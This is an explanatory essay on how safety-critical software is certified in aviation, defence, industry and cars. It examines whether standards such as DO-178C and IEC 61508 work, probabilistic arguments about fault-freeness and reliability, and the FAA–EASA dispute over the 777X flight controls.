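| | Pushchairs (BS 4792) | Military software (Def Stan 00-55) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements on the development process | 0 | 88 |
| Requirements on people and tools | 0 | 13 |
| Requirements on the product's internal properties | 17 | 14 |
| Requirements on how the product behaves in use | 11 | 0 |
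| Total | 28 | 115 |

An assessor can check all 28 requirements in the pushchair standard objectively, and engineers understand how each one relates to a child's safety. Comparing software standards with it is a little unfair, because a pushchair can hurt a child in a few well-known ways and a committee can write a test for each, whereas the dangerous behaviour of a program depends on what it controls. Fenton and Neil similarly wrote that prescriptive product standards suit mature designs and that most software is novel. Their stronger complaint is that committees had made particular methods compulsory before anyone had shown that they work. A lack of evidence for a method doesn't show that it fails, but it undermines a standard that makes people pay for it.

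McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, asked how much evidence there is that risk varies with the assurance level, as it should if the levels work as intended. He preferred evidence about the product to prescribed processes, but concluded that neither approach readily solves a problem that British law raises for software. The law requires an employer to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Applying that test to MC/DC or to a second version of a program requires knowing how much risk it removes.

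Thomas made a different argument against the levels. Having levels makes sense if stronger methods cost more, because a low-risk product then doesn't justify the expense. He argued that the methods which demonstrably reduce defects also save money, because finding and repairing mistakes late is expensive, so developers should use them at every level. He cited projects that had used SPARK, with the SPARK website as his source. If he was right, the standards require too little of developers at the lower levels. He also used the C-130J comparison as evidence against the levels, but that evidence is now much weaker.

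### What it means for a standard to work

Graydon and Holloway thought this question was hard to answer partly because committees rarely state in testable form what their standard should achieve. ISO 26262, for instance, offers guidance to "help avoid" risk, a claim that no result could contradict. Workshop participants gave four different accounts of what an effective standard does.

The most demanding account of how standards work is that they limit the uncertainty in a claim about the software, such as the claim that the tailplane program never drives the motor without a command. Each requirement catches some faults, and the certifier judges from all the requirements together whether a dangerous fault could remain. Graydon and Holloway consider this account the most relevant to approving a product, but they also say that nobody yet knows enough to claim that a standard does or doesn't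 work in this sense.

A more modest claim is that standards make developers less likely to repeat known mistakes. This is easier to check, but old rules may not suit new technology. For example, a rule against most backward jumps may have prevented errors in assembly language, but it does not apply to most modern languages.

Some participants thought that a standard works mainly by influencing people. Developers may learn good habits by reading it, and the expense of complying may keep out firms that lack the skills, such as the supplier of the worst C program on the C-130J. Several thought the best teams would keep building safe software without their standards. The remaining explanation is that a standard gives certifiers leverage, because a good certifier who can refuse approval can push a developer towards a safer design even if the standard is vague.

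These accounts lead to different decisions. If DO-178C works by keeping out incompetent firms, the committee could drop many objectives without harm so long as the rest stayed hard to meet. If it works as a set of filters, dropping an objective could let a fatal fault through. In 2014, when companies were pressing to remove objectives they considered unnecessary, Daniels warned that as long as nobody knows why the standard works, the industry might stop doing something that matters.

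Aviation's good accident record doesn't settle which account is right. Graydon and Holloway point out that developers' care may explain both their compliance with a standard and the safety of their software. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety either, because many products have too little operating time to reveal rare events, standards have changed between editions, and some assessors are more lenient than others. A standard that suited the aircraft of the 1990s may also suit newer ones less well, as their software becomes more complex and autonomous.

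Pilots also deserve some of the credit. Daniels recalled that when an air data unit failed and upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, the crew disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. He suspected that the industry had relied on its automation less than it thought.

### Studies that somebody could run

Graydon and Holloway did not think that any single study could settle whether a standard works. The most direct approach is to compare accidents, incidents or defects found in service across products built to different standards. They expected accidents to be too rare for this, and companies to be unwilling to release their defect records. Differences between industries would also make it hard to isolate the effect of the standards. If railway software failed less often than car software, the cause might be the standards or the fact that trains run on fixed tracks.

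Experiments on one technique at a time can show cause and effect. Researchers could plant known defects in a program, for example, and count how many each inspector finds. Professionals are hard to recruit, though, and students may not resemble them. A technique may also add less when combined with others that catch the same faults, so adding up separate results could overstate their combined benefit.

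The cheapest option is to test a condition that must hold for the standard to work. Researchers could give several assessors the same objective and see whether they interpret it the same way. If they don't, certification depends partly on who does the assessing. Other participants proposed checking whether assessors have the education to judge a safety argument, and whether software built to higher levels has fewer dangerous faults. These checks can expose a problem, but a standard that passes them all might still fail for a reason nobody has thought of.

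To make larger studies possible, Graydon and Holloway suggested that companies give their data to a trusted broker, who would remove the names before passing it to researchers. They also wanted employers to let engineers volunteer as experimental subjects, much as employers already let them review papers.

Daniels proposed an experiment that would not require company records. One team would verify an open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify the same program to Level C, then to Level B, then to Level A. Researchers would compare the defects found at each level with the effort spent. This would test the levels far more directly than the C-130J data did, because the teams would complete the verification each level requires.

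The design has weaknesses, though researchers could reduce them. One pair of teams is too few to separate the effect of the level from differences between the people, and the second team would know the program better by the time it reached Level A. An encryption library is also not much like flight-control software. If the teams worked on an old release, however, researchers could also take the defects that users have reported since then and count how many each level would have caught. To learn how much each level lowers the failure rate, they would then have to run the corrected versions under realistic conditions and wait for failures.

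## Can confidence in the development process be turned into a number?

Daniels's experiment would count the defects that each assurance level catches. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) questions whether anyone can judge standards for the most critical software by counting faults or failures. Developers of such software expect to find no faults at the final assessment and to see no failures in service, and an assessor who did find a fault would lose trust in the whole development.

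They suggested that the work done under a standard makes a certifier more confident that the software has no dangerous faults, a property they call fault-freeness. A developer who meets 71 objectives instead of 26 makes the same claim with a higher probability of being right. This explains why DO-178C has levels even though it is about correctness, and it gives the certifier a probability to use in calculations.

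### A probability of having no faults

Let p_nf be the probability that a program has no fault that could cause a failure of the severity in question. Let p_F|f be the probability that the program fails on a randomly chosen demand if it does have such a fault. A demand can be a whole flight. The probability that the program survives n independent demands is then

p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)^n

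The term p_nf covers the case in which the program has no fault. Such a program never fails, so this term doesn't shrink as the number of flights, n, grows. The rest of the formula covers a faulty program, whose chance of surviving all n flights falls as n grows.

Suppose the tailplane program has p_nf = 0.99 and, if it is faulty, fails once in 1,000 flights. Its chance of failing on the first flight is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10^-5. Its chance of completing 1,000 flights without failing is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.37, or about 0.994, and its chance of completing 100 million is still 0.99. A program known to fail once in 100,000 flights would have the same chance of failing on its first flight, but it would almost certainly fail within a million.

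*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern in the Knight and Leveson data. A program with the average failure probability of the 27 versions would have about one chance in a thousand of handling 10,000 inputs without failing. But six of the 27 never failed in a million tests, so a version picked at random has at least a 22 per cent chance of doing so. Popov and colleagues call such programs "effectively fault-free" because a million tests without a failure show that the failure probability is too low to matter over a much shorter life, but not that it is zero.

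US regulations require that no catastrophic failure condition be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby and colleagues suggested that p_nf above 0.99 might be enough to meet that requirement for one program. But an airliner has many programs. If a hundred are critical, and each has an independent 0.99 chance of being fault-free, the chance that all hundred are fault-free is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At least one therefore probably has a dangerous fault, although the fault may never cause a failure. For 99 per cent confidence that all hundred are fault-free, each would need p_nf of about 0.9999.

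The billion-hour target has the same weakness. If Rushby's fleet has a hundred failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the chance that none of them ever occurs is also 0.37. With a fixed failure rate, that chance keeps falling as the fleet flies more, but with fault-freeness it can't fall below 0.37.

Passengers also need protection in case the program is faulty. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers avionics software with a 90 per cent chance of having no catastrophic fault. If a faulty version would fail on one flight in a hundred, few people would accept the software. Evidence from flying therefore has to show that even a faulty version would fail rarely.

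In the slides for their 2014 talk, Rushby and colleagues estimated that the chance of survival stays "well above" p_nf if the program has already flown more than a tenth of the planned number of flights without failure. The A320 family had made over 62 million flights by then. By that estimate, a manufacturer planning for 100 million flights would need more than ten million without failure before certification.

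Rushby and colleagues' solution is to approve the aircraft in steps. A thousand test flights would support approval for the next 9,000, which 20 aircraft could fly in about six months. If those flights are free of failures, the manufacturer has 10,000 flights of experience to support the next 90,000, and so on. They believe this is the first scientific explanation of how software certification in aviation actually works.

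"Well above" is an overstatement. When failure-free flights are exactly a tenth of the total, the worst-case chance of survival is 0.993 if p_nf is 0.99 and 0.93 if p_nf is 0.9. The failure-free flights reduce the risk by about 30 per cent in each case, whereas raising p_nf from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces it tenfold, so the result depends almost entirely on p_nf.

### Where would 0.99 come from?

Rushby and colleagues had no measured value for p_nf. They proposed asking certifiers questions such as how many of 100 systems might ever fail because of a flawed low-level requirement, if all 100 had met the seven DO-178C objectives for checking those requirements. They also proposed counting certified systems that had never failed, and acknowledged weaknesses in both approaches.

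The certifiers' answers would be opinions, and Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that they would be accurate. People learn to estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

A company could use its own track record instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it would need 98 fault-free products in a row to reach a 0.99 probability that the next one is fault-free. The company would know only that the earlier products had run for a long time without trouble, not that they were fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo show that a failure probability very close to zero can replace zero in the calculation, but somebody still has to judge how similar the old and new products are.

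Another option is to estimate how many faults the developers made and how many they caught. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treated each review or test as a barrier that stops a share of the faults reaching it. They applied this to two projects at a company that makes safety-critical products. In the smaller one, with about 1,500 lines of code, the reviews of code and design caught at most 32 per cent of the faults present, static analysis at most 77 per cent and testing at most 48 per cent. Published figures for other projects were as high as 90 per cent for reviews, 86 per cent for static analysis and 90 per cent for testing.

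The difference has a large effect on p_nf. Suppose programmers make ten coding mistakes per thousand lines (an invented figure). With the company's best rates, 8 per cent of the mistakes get past all three barriers, which leaves an average of about 1.2 in the 1,500 lines. If the number left varies randomly around that average, the program has a 30 per cent chance of having none. With the best published rates, the chance is 98 per cent. Both percentages assume a mistake missed by a reviewer is no harder than others for a tester to find, and both leave out mistakes in the requirements. Bloomfield and Guerra had no field data for the small project, so they couldn't compare its predicted faults with what happened in service.

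The omission of requirements matters a great deal in aviation. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that "fault" has to be defined for the purpose at hand. A subcontractor may want to show only that its software meets a written specification, even if the specification is wrong, while a passenger cares about anything that could crash the aircraft. DO-178C takes the safety requirements from a separate process, so complying with it mainly supports the subcontractor's claim. If Daniels is right about the MCAS program on the 737 MAX, an assessor could have given MCAS a high p_nf in the subcontractor's sense, and the aircraft would still have crashed.

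### Starting from a partial belief

A prediction based on p_nf still requires a belief about how often the program would fail if it were faulty, and engineers have little evidence on which to base that belief. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by requiring only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90 per cent chance that the program has no fault. The method then takes every complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement, updates each one using the program's observed operation, and gives the most pessimistic prediction that results.

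Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety-critical system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without failure. Let p be the prior probability that the system has no fault, and let s be the chance that a faulty version would get through a year of the fleet's driving. The chance of a second clean year, given the first, is

[p + (1 − p)s²] / [p + (1 − p)s]

If s is close to zero, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean year is strong evidence that there is no fault. If s is close to one, a faulty system fails so rarely that next year is probably safe anyway. The prediction is worst for a value of s in between. When p = 0.9, the worst case is a faulty system with a 49 per cent chance of getting through a year, and the formula then gives a 97.4 per cent chance of another clean year. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no other belief about faulty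 versions gives a lower figure.

To see how much operating time this saves, compare the engineer with Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and so, after one failure-free year, sees only an even chance of a second. The last column of the table shows how many failure-free years the observer would need to be as confident as the engineer is after one.

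| Prior probability of no fault | Worst-case chance of a second clean year | Clean years needed without the prior belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 37 |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | about 400 |

Most of the reduction in observation time comes from the engineer's prior confidence rather than the data. An engineer who puts that confidence at 0.9 needs one year of failure-free operation instead of 37, but if the right figure was 0.5, the chance of a failure in the second year could be 17 per cent instead of under 3. The advantage also shrinks as the forecast extends beyond the years already observed, because the worst-case chance of survival falls back towards p, the prior confidence.

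Assuming that a faulty program is equally likely to have any failure probability from zero to one can make an engineer too optimistic after successful tests. The assumption looks very pessimistic because a faulty program would then fail half the time on average. But such a program would almost certainly fail in the first thousand demands, so a thousand demands without failure would nearly prove that there is no fault. With p = 0.5, this assumption gives a 99.95 per cent chance of surviving another thousand demands, while the true worst case is 83 per cent.

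Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a general solution that also covers records that include failures and beliefs stated over several ranges. They stress that a starting belief is conservative only for a particular claim and set of observations. An engineer who finds the worst-case starting belief for surviving the next thousand demands can't reuse it to put a cautious limit on the failure probability.

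The calculation also assumes that demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from this can matter a lot. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), by the same two researchers, shows that if a log records that the software failed but not how, even an attempt to use it cautiously may give a dangerously optimistic result.

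A single failure also invalidates the argument. Fault-free software can't fail, so p, the probability that the software is fault-free, drops to zero. A cautious engineer with no firm belief about faulty versions then has to assume the worst. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers who see a product they believed fault-free fail normally withdraw it or show that the failure had another cause.

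### How doubt dominates the early risk

An engineer may want to claim only that a program's failure probability is low, not that the program is perfect. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined an argument they had met in practice. An expert who is 99 per cent sure that a protection system fails less than once in 100,000 demands feels safe in assuming a rate of one in 1,000. But the expert has not said how often the system might fail if that belief is wrong. In the worst case it would fail on every demand, which makes the overall chance of failure about one in 100 per demand, ten times the assumed figure.

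Most people would think it too pessimistic to assume that the system is certain to fail if the claim is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) lets the assessor set an upper limit on the probability of failure instead. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that this probability is no worse than 10^-9 per flight and certain that it is no worse than 10^-3. The risk on the next flight could then be as high as about 0.01 × 10^-3, or 10^-5. That is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and strengthening the claim to 10^-12 with the same confidence would hardly reduce the risk.

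Accident-free operation lowers this limit gradually. In their example, an assessor who starts out 80 per cent sure that the risk is no higher than 10^-5 per demand needs about 1,000 accident-free demands before accepting a risk of 10^-4 on the next one. Without that prior confidence, an observer who treats every rate as equally likely at the start would need about 10,000. Getting close to 10^-5 takes the assessor much longer, and the worst-case risk never reaches it.

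*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) recommends adding a backup claim, such as "even if my figure of 10^-7 is wrong, I can still support 10^-4". Regulators already like to see such claims, although they would be superfluous if regulators fully believed the main claim. A backup claim reduces the risk most at the start, when there is little operating experience, and stops helping later.

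The numbers in these examples are only illustrative. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini wrote that a company or regulator would want to study how often safety claims had proved wrong, and how badly, before choosing real ones.

### Repairing faults as they appear

The calculations so far assume that the program doesn't change, but engineers repair faults they find in service. Bloomfield and Guerra used a bound on the failure rate that takes these repairs into account. If engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, a program released with N faults has an expected failure rate after T hours of at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. A fault that causes frequent failures is probably gone by then, and one that rarely causes them adds little to the rate. For one fault and a million hours, the bound is 3.7 × 10^-7 per hour, about an eighth of 3/t. Lowering the bound to 10^-9 per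 hour would still take 370 million hours.

Bishop went further in the 2013 paper that forecast half a million accidents a year from test results alone. He allowed for repairs that don't work, and he counted accidents instead of failures. If engineers have a probability p_fix of finding and removing a fault each time it causes a failure, the fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone. If a failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, then N faults cause at most N × p_acc/p_fix accidents over the life of the fleet. This limit doesn't depend on the failure rate, provided the fleet stays on the ground during each repair.

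His avionics example has one dangerous fault, a 10 per cent chance of a successful repair after each failure, and a 0.1 per cent chance that a failure causes an accident. That gives, on average, ten failures and 0.01 accidents. Airlines usually keep flying while engineers work on a fault, so he then allowed three months for each repair. He assumed a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour and ten new units entering service every month, each in use 60 per cent of the time. The totals rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

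Bishop divided 0.021 by the hours flown in five years, which he put at 16 million, and got a limit of 1.3 × 10^-9 accidents per hour. The 16 million seems to be a slip, because it assumes that all 600 units flew from the first day. His formula assumes that units enter service steadily, which gives 7.9 million hours and a limit of about 2.7 × 10^-9. That is still nearly forty times lower than the limit without repair, which would be 10^-4 × 0.001, or 10^-7. By Bishop's figures, software that failed ten times as often would raise the limit less than threefold, which is why he argued that further testing brings little benefit once the software is modestly reliable.

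The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of a successful repair is the same after every failure, however many attempts have already failed.
- Repairs introduce no new faults, and a failed repair leaves the failure rate unchanged.
- Thorough testing and analysis have left only one dangerous fault.
- Backup systems and pilots stop 999 failures in 1,000 from becoming accidents.

Bishop considered his estimates realistic, and he set p_fix low because engineers have to reconstruct an in-flight failure from recorded data. He admitted that some of his assumptions are strong. Repairs do introduce faults, as the medical recalls between 1992 and 1998 showed, although he suggested treating a new fault in the same code as a failed repair. The chance of an accident may also be far higher for some faults than for others. Pilots of the 737 MAX were supposed to overcome an MCAS malfunction,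 but two crews, less than five months apart, could not.

Early users carry most of the risk. Until the repair succeeds, the accident rate can be as high as 10^-7 per hour, and in the example the fleet takes almost seven months to accumulate ten failures. With the three-month delay added, nearly all of the 0.021 expected accidents would come in the first ten months, which a five-year average does not show. Bishop noted that standards and regulators did not accept arguments of this kind, and he suggested using his model to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be a 98 per cent chance that the software never caused an accident.

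### The gap between process and failure rate

Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, described the difficulty as an "inductive gap" between the quality of a development process and the failure rate of the product. Evidence that the developers of the press's cut-off followed a good process mainly shows that people can trust their documents and test results. Those results may still not show that the cut-off will stop the motor often enough. Habli and colleagues cite McDermid's view that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider this conclusive.

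In the written justification they want for each product, the developer would state what the cut-off must do and show which tests and analyses bear on it. This makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but an assessor still has to decide how strong an argument must be to support a claim of one failure in 2,000 demands.

The probabilistic methods do produce numbers, but the same judgement is hidden in their inputs. Anyone who says that Level A software has p_nf = 0.99 instead of 0.9 has already inferred a probability from the development process. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledged that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions achieves a given failure rate, and that general evidence on how well development methods work is not widely available. They thought that, for the time being, their approach would best suit organisations that collect good data on their own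 products. Regulators could use it to test how far a developer's claim depends on optimistic assumptions.

Engineers have checked a judgement of this kind at least once, at the Sizewell B reactor. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, statistical tests done after licensing supported the experts' figure of one failure in 1,000 demands with high confidence. But this is a single success with a modest target, and nobody had recorded how confident the experts were beforehand, so it can't show whether claims made with 99 per cent confidence are true 99 times in 100.

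Checking that would require data on many products. In June 2025, Strigini said that a report analysing airworthiness directives was still to come. Such a study could count the certified systems later found to have a dangerous software fault. The share with no known fault would be an upper estimate of p_nf, because some of those systems will have undiscovered faults.

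## Does the shortage of data explain why standards diverge?

One explanation for why the standards differ is that committees have never been able to check their theories of safety against results. A count of certified systems that later turned out to have dangerous faults would let them do this. Without such data, nobody can test whether software is safe because its developers were rigorous, because it meets its requirements or because somebody has made a sound argument for it, so nobody can rule out any of these theories. Each industry then writes rules and trains assessors around the theory it adopted, which keeps the standards different.

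Different people have argued for different parts of this chain of reasoning. In *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, McDermid (2002) found that safety standards share much, including the idea of a hazard and the aim of reducing risk, but diverge over systematic failures. He saw no agreement on what counts as adequate evidence about software, or on whether a more serious hazard calls for more of it. Ladkin (2005) similarly argued that specialists more or less agreed on how little testing reveals about rare faults, but disagreed about what reliability anyone may claim for a program.

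Ladkin later described how the shortage had shaped IEC 61508. A standard based on risk needs a tolerable rate of dangerous failures for each part of a system, but the committee set such rates only for hardware, because engineers generally didn't know how to evaluate them for software. He wrote that some people would call the result incoherent.

Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, thought that for any standard one could find respected experts who place no confidence in it and equally respected experts who trust it beyond a reasonable doubt. They added that companies have legal and business reasons to keep secret exactly how they comply, which makes the disagreement harder to settle.

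The shortage of data explains why a disagreement between standards lasts, but not why aviation settled on correctness and industry on rigour. Something else must have influenced those choices.

### Relays, programs and chips

One test of the explanation is to look at failures that engineers do have data on. A relay might cut the power to the motors in the airliner, the press and the car. In all three industries, engineers would combine the relay's known failure rate with those of the other parts and compare the total with a limit. The limits differ, from 10^-7 per hour for a continuous function at SIL 3 to about 10^-9 per hour for a catastrophic failure condition in aviation. Data on relay failures has given the industries a common method of calculation, but it hasn't settled how safe a system must be.

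The standards have no common method for the program that operates the relay. For example, DO-178C rules out failure rates, while IEC 61508 accepts some statistics. The explanation predicts this pattern, but relays and programs also differ in other ways. Daniels and Tudor point out that hardware statistics draw on well-understood mechanisms such as corrosion and fatigue, which software doesn't have. Standards might therefore diverge over software because it differs in kind from hardware, however much data exists.

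Complex chips help distinguish between these possibilities. They are hardware, but engineers design them in languages much like programming languages, and a design mistake ends up in every copy. Daniels and Tudor think their objections to software failure rates apply equally to these chips. Aviation regulators deal with design mistakes in chips through DO-254, a companion to DO-178C that also relies on disciplined development.

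In the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, experts from the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators left resistors, diodes and simple memory out of an analysis of design mistakes, but kept processors and programmable chips in. The excluded parts often have long service records, and testers can check them fully. The experts therefore distinguished between hardware that people have been able to check and hardware that they haven't.

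The regulators also treat random failures and design mistakes differently within one aircraft. For random failures, engineers draw a fault tree, which shows how small failures combine into the loss of a function, and give each small failure a probability. They may draw a second tree for design mistakes, but the regulators want no probabilities in it.

Publishing more records wouldn't give engineers the kind of failure data for new software that they have for relays. In a 1996 paper that Daniels and Tudor quote, Littlewood wrote that hardware engineers have "a considerable advantage", because earlier use of a component type can supply failure data for the conditions the new system will meet. Even if airlines released every record they hold, a new program would still have no operating hours of its own. But a committee can compare theories without knowing how often one new program will fail.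 It needs to know whether programs built to Level A fail less often on average than those built to Level B, and service records could at least begin to show that.

### One mistake in every computer

The FAA and EASA have disagreed about a comparison that nobody has tested. In a fly-by-wire airliner, several computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and if they all run the same program, they all have its faults.

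The rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, but it was unclear how they applied to a single error. Under the FAA's definitions, an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The Certification Management Team experts found that the guidance called for engineers to consider such errors, but did not explicitly state what effects a single error could be allowed to have.

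EASA would not rely on careful development alone. It told industry that it required independence but not dissimilar software, meaning separately written programs for the same job. The opposing view was that development assurance, aviation's term for disciplined development under DO-178C and its companion documents, could by itself make dangerous mistakes unlikely enough.

The FAA disagreed with EASA, but its position was probably more complicated. The withdrawn position paper that EASA relied on came from the FAA's own Certification Authorities Software Team. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Boeing executive said that the FAA had told the company to look for more dissimilar components in the flight controls of its new 777X, according to the aviation journalist Geoffrey Thomas in *Boeing provides detail for the 777X EIS delay* (2021).

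Most accounts of the 777X say the pressure came from EASA. The Business Standard's *Boeing recovery sidetracked by regulatory tussles on big jets* reports that EASA's approach could have forced Boeing to add a fallback unless thorough analysis could prove the existing design safe. Boeing defended the design by citing the long safety record of the 777 and 787, according to Aviation Week's *EASA-Boeing Compromise Is A Positive Move For 777X*. That record was only partly relevant, since the 777X shares its method of roll control with the 787 but not with the older 777. Boeing still replaced some circuit cards and power supplies in the flight-control electronics.

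Ian Won wrote to Boeing for the FAA, warning that late changes to the electronics must not introduce new problems. EASA had not yet agreed a way forward at that time. Norris and Flottau report in *EASA, Boeing Agree On 777X Certification Criteria* that Boeing and EASA later agreed on the certification criteria.

Neither agency has an experiment that would decide the question. Researchers could give some professional teams the budget for one very thoroughly checked program and other teams the same budget for two different programs, then run the programs under realistic conditions and count the dangerous failures. Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed that separately written programs often fail together, but nobody in that experiment spent the money for a second version on checking the first. The comparison would take a very long time, because good teams should produce few failures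 under either arrangement.

The regulators settled much of the dispute without the missing failure data. Experts from the four agencies met from February 2022 to April 2025, and the FAA's *Certification Management Team Secretariat Task Specific Team (CMTS TST)* page gives 8 May 2025 as the date of approval. They found that their rules and guidance were already equivalent, so the dispute had been about interpretation. They agreed that manufacturers must use development assurance to keep mistakes rare and must also design systems to limit the harm from any mistake that gets through.

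A second program is only one way to limit the harm from a design mistake. The Certification Management Team gives the example of a flap controller whose two channels use identical chips, so one design mistake in the chip could make both channels send the same wrong flap position. The flight-control computer checks a code attached to the data, rejects the corrupted value and uses a safe default. Diversity also has to suit the mistake. Using different compilers for two computers protects against a compiler fault but not against a wrong requirement that both programs follow.

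The four agencies want this protection as far as practical, but accept that complex flight controls may not have it everywhere. A manufacturer can use service history to help justify a remaining gap, but only in limited cases and not usually for a whole system. Boeing's defence of the 777X would therefore carry limited weight under the agreement. How much protection is enough remains a matter of "experienced judgment", and the agencies said they could not fully align their verdicts without becoming too prescriptive. They advised manufacturers to discuss each design with the regulator early.

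The agreement covers only large aeroplanes. European guidance on common mistakes in electric vertical take-off aircraft is separate, and EUROCAE (2025) has announced a revised edition. The agencies had not assessed the FAA's 2024 revision of its safety rules, although they expected it to make little difference.

### Agreement without data

The United States and Europe share one text for airborne software, which RTCA publishes as DO-178C and EUROCAE as ED-12C. The committee that wrote it had no failure data that other industries lacked, so a shortage of data doesn't force standards to diverge.

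Trade is a likely reason for the agreement. Manufacturers sell the same airliner on both sides of the Atlantic and don't want to satisfy two sets of rules. The four agencies began their talks after industry complained that differing criteria made approvals slow and inefficient. Fewer firms have to satisfy both DO-178C and IEC 61508 with the same product, so there is presumably less pressure to merge the two standards.

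The shared text also did not prevent the dispute over flight controls. Both agencies accepted DO-178C as a good way to develop software but disagreed about whether it was enough. Similarly, in their 2025 agreement they settled definitions, procedures and paperwork by discussion but left the acceptable amount of remaining risk to judgement.

### Other reasons for the differences

Because committees adapt existing text, a standard often resembles its predecessor more than it resembles standards for similar machines. A car's steering motor is more like an airliner's tailplane motor than the safety cut-off on an industrial press, since it works continuously and can't just stop when the car is moving fast. Yet the software rules in ISO 26262 resemble those for the press, because the car industry adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508. DO-178C also stays close to its predecessor.

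Inherited text can also stay in a standard despite strong objections. In the 2015 mailing-list post *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor wanted a standard to drop software reliability altogether, or at least to carry a disclaimer that not everyone believed in the approach. Ladkin offered two descriptions of IEC 61508, as a triumph of consensus-building in a fractious discipline and as an example of what happens when people standardise by consensus without having much consensus. With good failure data, one side might have had to give way.

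Some differences between the standards come from the equipment they cover. Thomas noted that many techniques for safety-critical systems began in process industries such as chemical plants. A protection system there often acts only on demand and can shut the plant down, so its reliability target may be modest enough to test. The tailplane program runs throughout the flight, and nobody can test it enough to show that it meets its failure limit. The committee behind IEC 61508 therefore had more reason than the aviation committee to keep statistics in its standard.

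Ladkin describes how much a safe state can help, using a two-channel design that Littlewood and Rushby analysed. Channel A does the full job, while channel B only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails. B is simple enough for an assessor to argue that it may have no faults at all. The probability of a dangerous failure on demand is then at most

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that A fails, p_B is the probability that B has any fault, and C is the probability of a shared cause, such as a misunderstood requirement. If p_A and p_B are both 10^-3 and C is 10^-5, the result is 1.1 × 10^-5. Ladkin took C from the lowest figure that Britain's nuclear industry lets anyone claim for shared causes, so a convention supplies about nine-tenths of the answer. (He quotes that limit per operating hour but uses it per demand.)

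Differences in equipment don't fully explain the divergence, because IEC 61508 also covers continuous functions. At SIL 4, it sets failure rates as low as 10^-9 per hour, which are as far beyond what testing can demonstrate as aviation's. The equipment explanation also partly depends on the shortage of data, since on-demand systems are easier to assess mainly because engineers can collect enough demands.

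Who certifies a product probably affects how developers present evidence and who checks it. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, buys its own systems, so it can ask a contractor for a safety case for a particular system. But the car and industrial controller industries use similar tables of software techniques, even though American carmakers certify their own vehicles and makers of industrial controllers often hire outside assessors.

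Britain's legal tradition is part of the explanation. Employers there must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which gives them a reason to justify their decisions in writing, and a safety case is a natural place to do it. But the law can't be the whole reason, because the Ministry of Defence once prescribed methods and ISO 26262 requires safety cases from carmakers in many countries.

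Boeing and EASA have different interests because Boeing has to pay for a redesign and the delay that follows, while EASA doesn't. Each has reason to prefer the evidence that suits it. Neither can show whether a second program is worth its cost, because nobody knows how much risk it would remove.

Holloway and Johnson suspected that experts disagree partly because the questions they argue over are too broad. In *Towards a comprehensive consideration of epistemic questions in software system safety* (2009), they proposed breaking "How do we know the system is safe?" into smaller questions on which people might agree. They eventually listed 21, such as what it means for a new system to be "at least as safe as" the one it replaces. In practice, engineers answer this question by comparing hazards, which can miss changes in how people behave. For example, some researchers argue that drivers with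 anti-lock brakes brake later and harder.

The talks between the four regulators fit this suggestion well. The experts found that inconsistent terminology had made communication harder, and they made progress after separating how rare mistakes are from how much harm they can do. But a narrower question can still need data, as the question of sufficient protection did. Holloway and Johnson themselves proposed studies of how well existing methods had worked, and they wanted committees to write standards only after credible evidence existed.

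### Which differences would data settle?

| Difference | Could failure data settle it? | What else keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a software level corresponds to a failure rate | Largely, for levels whose failures are common enough to count | Aviation's strictest limits are beyond practical testing |
| Which techniques each level requires | Partly, if researchers could separate the techniques from the skill of the teams | Inherited texts and the cost of change |
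| Whether flight controls need a second, different program | Partly, because joint failures are rare | Cost, and the risk that added complexity brings new faults |
| Whether developers must write a safety case | Partly, by comparing products with and without one | Law, and the relationship between buyer and developer |
| How low the tolerable failure rate should be | No | Judgements about acceptable harm |
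| Who examines the evidence | Hardly | Law and the structure of each industry |

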